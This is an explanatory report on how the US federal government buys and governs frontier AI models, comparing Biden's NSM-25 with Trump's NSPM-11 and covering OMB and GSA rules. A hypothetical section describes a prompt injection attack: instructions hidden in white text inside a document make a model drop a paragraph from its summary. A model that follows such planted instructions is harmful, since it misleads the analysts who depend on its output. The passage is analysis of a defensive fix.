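# How the US Federal Government Adopts and Governs Frontier AI Models

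## Who sets the rules for federal use of AI, and with what instruments

The US federal government does much of its work with AI that it did not build. Soldiers, intelligence analysts and benefits clerks use models from a handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The most capable are frontier models, which are general-purpose models that perform at or near the best level available at the time. A single general-purpose model can summarise a regulation, write software and translate a foreign broadcast. The company trains the model, usually keeps the underlying files, and can change the model after the sale, so an agency's purchase of access is more like a subscription than a purchase of equipment.

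Frontier AI models came from companies that raised private money and sold to the public, unlike the atomic bomb, which the government developed in its own laboratories, or the Apollo spacecraft, which it paid contractors to build to its specifications. The public has sometimes had better models than government staff with security clearances. President Trump acknowledged this "capability gap" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his memorandum on AI in national security, and told the military and intelligence agencies to close it. Under the memorandum, they adapt commercial or open-source models, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on a web page, GSA's *Buy SI*, much as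 it would office software.

A presidential order to federal officials does not bind the companies that sell AI to the government, such as Anthropic. A company's duties come from statutes and from the contracts it signs. Some statutes, including the Defense Production Act, give the executive direct power over companies. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains how the Act came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. But the Act is a blunt tool, and much of federal AI policy is an effort to write White House requirements into contracts.

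### Civilian systems and national security systems

Federal AI use falls under two sets of rules, one for national security systems and one for civilian systems, and which set applies depends more on the computer system than on the agency. A national security system is a federal information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The legal definition is in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which Trump cited in his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll and personnel. A chatbot that drafts job advertisements for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) can therefore fall under the civilian rules, while the same model on a secret network falls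 under the national security rules.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, is the main rule-maker for civilian agencies. Its current memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, requires extra safeguards where AI output drives decisions about people's rights or safety. The General Services Administration (GSA) writes purchasing terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, publishes standards that are voluntary unless a higher authority makes them mandatory.

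The President sets policy for national security systems by memorandum, and a 2014 information-security statute divides authority among the officials below him. NSPM-11 follows that division. The Secretary of Defense is responsible for the Pentagon's most sensitive systems, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) for those of the intelligence agencies, and the heads of other agencies for their own national security systems. As far as the law permits, each must cut off companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but each may grant waivers of up to a year. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, issues common rules. Trump re-established it in June 2026 and made the director of the National Security Agency the "national manager" for these systems (Edwards 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

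The separation between national security systems and other federal systems is less strict than this suggests. Trump told OMB and the Committee to write the policy on AI in national security systems together, and to keep it as close to M-25-21 as appropriate. The DNI, Jay Clayton, also has a voice well outside classified systems. In October 2026, Trump put him and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its work includes outreach to consumers and religious organisations, which is an unusual job for an intelligence chief (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

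### Six instruments and how long they last

The rules come in six main kinds of document.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How a successor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Agencies, the President and any companies within its terms | Only with another statute |
| Executive order | The President | Officials of the executive branch | With a new order, on the first day in office |
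| National security memorandum | The President | The officials it addresses, mostly in defence and intelligence | With a new memorandum |
| OMB memorandum | The director of OMB | Agencies, for their civilian systems | With a new memorandum |
| Agency directive | The head of a department, or a delegate | That department's staff | With a new directive; the President can also order a change |
| Contract clause | A contracting officer and a vendor, by agreement | That vendor, and sometimes its subcontractors | By renegotiating, ending or not renewing the contract |

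Even a statute often requires changes to an agency's purchasing rules before it affects contracts. Congress prohibited certain contracts with Chinese military companies in two annual defence acts. The Department of Defense then had to add those sections to its purchasing rules, which it did through a memorandum to contracting officers, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul*.

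Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* defines executive orders as directives that tell executive officials to take or stop some action. They are easy to revoke. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

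*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) points out that revoking Biden's order did not address what agencies had already done under it. OMB's Biden-era guidance stayed in force until April 2025, and the memoranda that replaced it kept much of its structure: a chief AI officer in each agency, public inventories of AI uses, and testing before riskier systems go into service. Brookings made its comparison when the new memoranda were a few weeks old, about a year before agencies had to comply, so its finding of continuity applies to the rules and not to how agencies carried them out.

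A national security memorandum has much the same force as an executive order, but it can be partly secret. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, for example. NSPM-11 also replaced NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, "and associated guidance", which made it broader than the revocation of January 2025. Trump could easily have cancelled NSM-25 earlier, but he left it in place for more than sixteen months of his term.

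Presidential orders and memoranda normally create no rights that outsiders can enforce against the government in court, and NSPM-11 ends with the usual disclaimer saying so. If an agency ignores the memorandum, it is up to the President and his appointees to correct it. A citizen harmed as a result would have to base a lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution, while a vendor could also base one on its contract.

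Between the agency's directive and the contract clause is the procurement regulation, which sets out the terms for contracting officers to use. Changing it formally requires public notice and comment. Agencies in a hurry issue a "class deviation", an instruction to depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts. The Pentagon is overhauling its purchasing rules this way, with deviations first and formal rulemaking afterwards, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. However, a later official can withdraw a deviation as quickly as an earlier one issued it, while removing a finished regulation takes another rulemaking.

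### From a President's sentence to a vendor's duty

In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This instruction is addressed to officials, so it does not directly bind vendors. The law firm Crowell & Moring nonetheless advised AI companies in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) to watch the memorandum's policies closely, since agencies would probably turn them into contract requirements.

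Military contract language can be slow to become public. When the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that it would write "any lawful use" of AI into its contracts, it had not released the wording, according to a LexBlog post. An executive order on political bias in AI has a fuller public record.

Trump signed that order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It covers large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Models that agencies buy "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts, must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must admit uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments", with some exceptions, such as judgments the user asks for. The order set requirements for what agencies buy but did not yet oblige any company to do anything.

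In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 to implement the order across the government. The memorandum still bound only agencies. Brookings explains that binding a contractor usually requires a provision in the procurement regulations or in an agency's own rules.

GSA wrote a contract clause and took two rounds of public comment on it. The second round drew more than 75 responses, and several companies and experts objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, a class deviation effective 19 October 2026. Under the clause, the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to put "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first. This makes the President's language a contractual duty for any company that signs a contract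 containing the clause.

The contract clause sets weaker requirements for the model's output than the passages of Trump's order it is based on, but gives the government more oversight. It replaces "shall be truthful" with a requirement to make reasonable efforts, and drops the ban on partisan judgments. However, it lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days.

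The Pentagon applied the same order through its own contract language. On 20 October 2026, about fifteen months after Trump signed the order, the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers template language for solicitations and contracts. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department tailor the wording to the purchase, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Two offices that buy the same model can therefore hold its maker to different terms.

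### Turning points, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets standards for AI across the government.
- March 2024: OMB issues the first binding government-wide safeguards for agencies' use of AI.
- October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, on AI in national security.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump orders a review of actions taken under it, and an AI action plan within 180 days.
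- April 2025: OMB replaces the Biden guidance with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump signs the order on biased models.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order seeking one national AI policy in place of differing state laws.
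- January 2026: the Pentagon announces that its AI contracts will permit "any lawful use".
- February 2026: the Pentagon gives Anthropic an ultimatum over limits on the use of its models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government review of new models before release.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- 25 September 2026: Anthropic loses its appeal against the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, as Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported.
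- 29 September 2026: Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" for federal purposes, and technology executives sign a separate accord, both covered by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the AI task force under the DNI and the trade commission's chairman.
- 19 October 2026: GSA's AI clause takes effect.
- 28 November 2026: the deadline passes for the President's science adviser to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence".

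### "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434 has changed the wording of federal documents more than their meaning. In the order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on AI covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards goals that people set. This includes the strongest frontier model and can include a simple forecasting program.

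Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording (Wiley, 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*), and federal law covers the same technologies unless Congress amends it. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The proposal will have no legal effect until Congress enacts it.

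Agencies have complied unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records alone. On its purchasing page, GSA now advises agencies to consult their "Chief SI Officer", but a link further down is to "2025 GSA AI use cases". In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the twelve projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their descriptions.

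The new name also resembles an existing term with a different meaning. Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence", one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while a federal "SI tool" may be a program that sorts email. The text below keeps "AI", the term used in the statutes and in the memoranda that agencies have to apply.

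## The 2024 and 2026 presidential memoranda on AI in national security

President Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. One of its main aims, shared by Trump's NSPM-11, was to get commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts. Biden noted in the memorandum that the latest advances had come "mostly outside of Government" and warned that the country risked losing ground to its competitors unless agencies acted with "responsible speed". Trump wanted the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", according to the White House's published text of NSPM-11.

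NSM-25 is by far the longer document, at nearly 40 pages according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. Much of the extra length covers matters other than agencies' own use of AI, such as visas for foreign researchers, power lines for data centres and the screening of DNA orders. Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for the technology. Trump devoted nearly all of NSPM-11 to the second objective and left out the third. Its main diplomatic provision requires the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI.

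On commercial models, the two memoranda differ mostly in emphasis. Biden thought one shared general-purpose system might replace many single-purpose tools, and told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to find ways for several agencies to share access. Trump also wants agencies to share models but puts more weight on having several suppliers.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses under Biden

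Biden left the detailed safeguards to a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied wherever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech or assembly
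- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics
- detect a person's emotional state from data about them, unless there was a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
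- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, without rigorous testing and trained people responsible for the estimate
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

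The list was less restrictive than its title, "Prohibited AI Use Cases", suggests. The items on free speech and discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Agencies could still use AI to estimate casualties or write intelligence reports if they met the conditions, and the ban on emotion detection had a broad exception. The firmest prohibitions were on tracking people for exercising their rights, inferring traits from biometrics, deciding immigration cases and removing people from nuclear decisions.

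The framework also had a category of "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety, among other things. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. The category also allowed AI to influence some decisions that it was prohibited from making. For example, AI could influence the decision on an asylum claim but could not make the final decision.

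Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, check the quality of the data behind it, and test it in realistic conditions. If the agency could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get a description of the data from the vendor. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Agencies also had to train operators on the system's limits and guard against people trusting its output too readily.

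An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a specific application, for up to a year at a time. One permitted ground was that the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the total number of waivers each year. This gave a lot of discretion to one official, whose job also included promoting AI within the agency.

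### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump organised his policy under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must look for missions where AI would help and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying it. Under adaptation, they must start from commercial or open-source products, choose ones suited to the intended use, and share the results across the military and intelligence agencies where possible.

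The memorandum's assurance pillar requires AI systems to have four qualities, each of which the memorandum defines. The requirement would apply, for example, to a model that an intelligence agency uses to translate intercepted radio messages.

- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The model translates the languages it is meant for, day after day.
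- *Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The translations stay accurate when the recording is noisy or the speaker uses an unfamiliar dialect.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue a given set of objectives. The agency can get the model to favour literal translation over fluent English.
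- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Staff notice when the model starts to invent phrases, and can correct it or take it out of service.

The definitions include no thresholds, so an agency cannot use them to determine how many mistranslations are too many. They also do not specify who does the steering and correcting. For most commercial frontier models, the developer does much of the steering during training, before the agency sees the model.

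A tool can have all four of these qualities even when its owner uses it to do harm. NSM-25's definition of "AI safety" covered harm to individuals and society from both misuse and accidents. NSPM-11 has no such definition and deals with misuse mainly under accountability. It prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful or unauthorised surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance at every level.

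The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Most of the accountability pillar does restate existing law. The pillar also relies on the chain of command, whereas Biden's framework had governance boards and privacy and civil-liberties officers who reported to the head of the agency. However, Congress created some of those officers' posts by statute, so a presidential memorandum cannot abolish them.

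Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on its natural reading includes the framework and its list of prohibited uses. Statutes and departments' own policies still apply, so the rescission did not make all of those uses lawful. The status of the guidance that departments wrote to carry out the framework is less clear. Trump told agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance" after the new rules come out, which suggests that he expected some of the old ones to stay in effect until then. The high-impact category could also return, since the new governance policy for national security systems is to follow M-25-21 where appropriate, and M-25-21 has such a category.

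### Testing, buying, staffing and computing

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each agency tests its high-impact systems in realistic conditions before use | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the DNI write standard testing methods for all national security agencies; a test range follows if Congress funds it |
| Procurement | A working group recommends changes to federal purchasing rules within 210 days, including simpler bidding for newcomers | Defence and intelligence agencies revise their own processes within 120 days, to bring in models from several vendors quickly |
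| Talent | Faster visas for foreign experts, faster security clearances, scholarships | Special hiring and pay powers, a reserve of outside experts, a training curriculum |
| Computing | Agencies consider large-scale AI when they plan facilities; the White House speeds up permits for data centres and power supply | A roadmap for access to computing, including high-security AI facilities |
| Records | Annual inventories of high-impact uses, and annual reports to the President for at least five years | The new governance policy must include reporting requirements |

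The biggest change in this table is in immigration policy. Biden made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States. Trump did not mention foreign talent in NSPM-11, and his staffing measures cover federal hiring, training and outside advisers.

The two memoranda have similar aims for procurement but pursue them differently. Under Biden's, a working group could only recommend changes to the government-wide purchasing regulation, and the council that writes the regulation then had to consider whether to propose them. Trump's assigned procurement changes directly to the agencies that buy the models. This is quicker, but vendors may face different terms from each agency because each runs its own process.

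### The no-disable rule

The assurance pillar also contains a rule that NSM-25 lacks. For AI systems that personnel "depend on for their missions", agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the systems' use, disable or degrade them, or "materially modify" them "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

Read literally, the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modifying the system. A company could then make approved changes, but could not hold the power to switch a system off, even if the government agreed. Under the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, no one can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system "without prior approval", so the approval requirement covers all three actions. The fact sheet also omits the word "materially", so even the smallest change would require approval. Only the memorandum binds officials, but a contracting officer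 looking for simple language could easily copy the fact sheet.

The word "capability" is harder to deal with, because a contract clause can take away a company's right to switch off a model but not its ability to. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can stop answering the agency's queries. To remove that ability, the agency would need a copy of the model's files on machines it controls, with no licence check that depends on the company. AI companies guard those files closely because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Trump named "contractual clauses" first among the ways to enforce the rule, so he probably expected a promise to be enough in at least some cases.

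Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* connects the memorandum's contract provisions with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models.

### A hypothetical safety update

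Suppose a company supplies a model to an intelligence agency, whose analysts use it to summarise captured documents. The company's engineers discover that the model will follow instructions hidden in a document, perhaps in white text on a white page, to leave a paragraph out of its summary. They retrain the model to ignore such instructions, but as a side effect the new version refuses slightly more requests about explosives. The company would normally send an update like this to all its customers the same night.

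Analysts depend on this model, so the no-disable rule applies. The company needs approval if the change is "material", which the memorandum does not define. Only the agency can judge this, because the company cannot see its classified work and does not know how often analysts ask about explosives. The company may think the change is not material because the summaries look the same as before, while an agency that studies roadside bombs might find the new version useless. In practice, the company would have to report almost every change and let officials decide which ones matter.

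A release note sent after the update would not be enough, because the rule requires approval as well as knowledge. Trump did not specify which official must give the approval or how soon. The review protects the agency from unwelcome changes by the company, but it also delays fixes. If a review takes three weeks, analysts spend that time using a model that an enemy can manipulate by planting a document, even though under the same rule no adversary may have the capability to degrade the system.

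Control over updates also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on a network with no connection to the company, the company cannot push an update, so agency staff have to install the new files themselves. They can keep the old version in case the new one performs worse. If the company serves the model from its own cloud, it can replace the model overnight. The agency then needs a contractual right to stay on a fixed version and a way to check that it is getting that version.

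A good contract could resolve most of these problems by naming the approving official, setting a deadline of a few hours for urgent fixes, and approving certain kinds of fix in advance. Advance approval seems compatible with the memorandum's wording if the company still tells the agency what it has changed.

The outcome is less clear if the agency refuses the update because it prefers a model that answers more questions about explosives. The company then has a product in service that it considers unsafe, and it cannot withdraw the model because that would prevent its use. It could wait for the contract to end, but the memorandum does not address what happens if personnel still depend on the model when the licence expires.

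### Ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct"

A company that kept installing updates without approval could lose its government business. The government must cut off companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, even on contracts where they are only subcontractors. The subcontractor provision matters for AI because an agency can receive a model as part of another firm's product.

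The rule allows the government to terminate a contract for default or for convenience. It can terminate for default when the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, and the contractor may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. It can terminate for convenience when ending the contract suits the government, which generally pays for the work done so far. If a company acts against the administration's policy without breaching its contract, the agency would normally have to terminate for convenience.

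The phrase "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern" seems to rule out action over a single incident, but officials otherwise have wide discretion. The memorandum does not specify a number of incidents or a time limit, and it includes no procedure for a company to contest the finding or correct its conduct. An agency can end a contract over conduct unrelated to that contract. Many of the policies in the four pillars are instructions to agencies, so it is unclear what would count as a company violating them.

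It is especially unclear whether a company violates the policy by limiting what the government may do with its model. The introduction to the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz describes the rule as applying to companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology", but the memorandum does not mention usage limits. Officials could argue that a limit "prevents use" of a system, which the no-disable rule forbids. A company could reply that it has only declined to sell a certain use, and that the system works as the contract provides. The company's reading fits the text better for limits that the government accepted when it signed the contract, but it fits less well for limits that the company adds later.

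The one-year waivers are for cases where an agency needs the company for national security. Possible grounds include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence on threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not say whether an agency can renew a waiver.

Biden's 2024 framework also allowed waivers of up to a year, but those let agencies use an AI system without one of the required safeguards, whereas the 2026 waivers let them keep doing business with a company that has violated the policy.

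### The deadlines of September and October 2026

Trump set eleven tasks with deadlines in his 2026 memorandum. The 90-day tasks were due on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day tasks on 3 October. The last column of the table shows what outsiders could expect to see if officials completed each task.

| Due | Task | Responsible | What the public might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense | Probably the new directive |
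| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | Possibly the policy |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not named | Nothing |
| 3 September | Write a roadmap for computing, including a test range | The President's science adviser and OMB | Possibly a summary, or budget requests |
| 3 October | Revise procurement to bring in models from several vendors | Pentagon, DNI and agencies with intelligence units | New contract terms |
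| 3 October | Form security partnerships with willing AI companies | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | Company announcements |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | Little |
| 3 October | Begin to set up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | A call for members |
| 3 October | Develop and implement an AI curriculum for staff | DNI and Pentagon | Little |
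| 3 October | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | DNI, Pentagon and NSA | A document, after White House review |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon, through NSA, and DNI | Unclassified parts, after White House review |

Some of these tasks can be formally completed with little work. The personnel office, for example, only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve of experts by October, which might require only a few meetings. The security partnerships are more concrete and can include sharing threat intelligence, helping companies vet their staff, and staging mock attacks on AI systems. One aim is to stop "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum combines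 closer ties to AI companies with orders to protect their models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

Public evidence does not confirm that officials finished any of the eleven. The update to the weapons directive was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The Pentagon may have issued it since then without attracting notice. Some in Congress were more worried that the update would be rushed than that it would be late. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the risks of updating the directive rapidly and asked how he would mitigate them.

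A few other tasks show signs of progress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) set out the structure of the Committee on National Security Systems, which has to help write the governance policy. Norris pointed out in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that NSPM-12 also coordinates with the computing roadmap. These steps prepared for the work but did not complete it. The Pentagon had already begun work on procurement, announcing agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The template contract language it sent to its buyers on 20 October may also be part of this task.

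The contract-termination rule has no deadline, although Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists it among the 90-day tasks. Agencies could begin applying it the day Trump signed the memorandum.

### Did the earlier rules slow adoption?

Trump justified NSPM-11 partly by arguing in the memorandum that previous administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. The White House fact sheet specifically blames NSM-25 for burdening adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraging reliance on one vendor.

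Biden's officials had described the rules' purpose very differently, telling reporters that they would ensure access to "the latest and most powerful AI" while limiting its misuse, according to PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech’s promise*. Still, the framework created work for agencies, which had to complete an assessment, testing, an evaluation and an inventory entry for each high-impact use, and seek a waiver to skip a step. Some provisions would also strike this White House as ideological, such as the requirement that chief AI officers "promote equity and inclusion" within their agencies' AI governance.

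But the timing does not fit the White House's account well. Biden signed NSM-25 with 88 days left in office, and agencies had 180 days to start following the framework's minimum practices. That deadline fell in late April 2025, three months into Trump's term. If these rules slowed agencies down, they did so mostly under Trump, who left them in force until June 2026. Older procurement and security rules may well have caused delays, but NSPM-11 and the fact sheet do not cite any late projects.

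The claim about single vendors is even weaker. Biden's working group on procurement was supposed to help inexperienced companies compete, so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems". The Pentagon also reached its agreements with eight companies while NSM-25 was in force. Any dependence on one vendor came from how agencies bought AI, not from the memorandum's text.

### Continuity or a new model

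Small Wars Journal describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Horowitz disagrees. Apart from the White House's rhetoric, he finds "more continuity than change" in policy. He points out that experts in both parties have long wanted human commanders to be accountable for military AI, and that an update to the weapons directive was coming anyway.

Horowitz's reading is largely right about the aims. Both Presidents directed agencies to buy commercial models, test them, hire more experts and build more computing capacity. The reading is less convincing about safeguards, because NSPM-11 omits the list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category, the inventories and the published waiver totals. The governance policy due in September could restore many of these safeguards by copying the civilian rules, or it could restore very few, and Horowitz's reading will hold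 up only if that policy is strong.

His own doubts are mainly about the people who will carry out the memorandum. He argues that this White House has spent its term acting as if executive power has no limits, so its promises about accountability and the rule of law carry less weight than an earlier administration's would have. He also asks how the country benefits if the Pentagon deprives itself of Anthropic's technology and talent.

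Nguyen thinks the memorandum introduces a distinct approach, which he calls "assured intelligence". The government depends on technology that it did not design and cannot replicate, so it needs other ways to make sure it can trust what it buys. The government offers companies lucrative contracts and help with security, threatens to end the contracts of those that break the rules, and brings in several rivals so that none becomes indispensable. It also checks the products with its own tests. In his view, this approach requires both speed and safeguards, and agencies do not have to trade one for the other.

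Under NSM-25, a civilian standards body was assigned to check frontier models for dangers to the public. Biden left each national security agency to evaluate the models it planned to use, and had the NSA and the Energy Department build their own classified tests. Nguyen therefore overstates one difference between the administrations when he writes that Biden sent frontier models to the civilian body for voluntary testing, while Trump has brought testing in-house. NSPM-11 adds a plan for common testing methods and a shared test range. The range depends on money from Congress, and without good tests an agency has only the vendor's word that a model is robust or controllable.

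Nguyen also notes that although the memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, it does not establish who decides what is lawful when a company and an agency disagree. It could be the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Nguyen wants Congress to decide, by writing the surveillance ban and the main assurance rules into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which would also make both harder for the next President to undo.

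## Rules for civilian agencies: inventories, high-impact uses and waivers

The civilian rules that Trump presented as a model in NSPM-11 are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the memo on 3 April 2025. It covers every executive department and agency, including independent regulators. It replaced a Biden-era OMB memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10.

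M-25-21 places few requirements on most uses of AI. With some exceptions, an agency must list these uses publicly each year. It must take further precautions only with high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights, safety, access to services or a few other interests. Each agency decides which of its own uses meet that definition.

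### Officers, boards and plans

Vought gave each agency 60 days to appoint or keep a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory and sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses. The two dozen or so largest agencies had 90 days to set up a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and members from offices such as budget, legal, privacy and civil rights. An existing committee could serve as the board.

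Large agencies had 180 days, until 30 September 2025, to publish an AI strategy describing their most important uses and how they would remove barriers to new ones. By the same date, every agency had to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Around the deadline, FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. Internal policies, including one on generative AI, were due within 270 days.

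Vought also required agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use, preferably officials responsible for the programme's results. These officials know the work well and can decide quickly, but they often have the most to gain from deploying the tool.

### The high-impact test

Officials applying the test look at what the AI produces and how the agency uses it. OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring, benefits decisions and fraud detection. A use outside the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

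An official can rebut the presumption that an AI use is high-impact by writing down why the use does not meet the definition and notifying the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. OMB receives the written explanation only if it asks.

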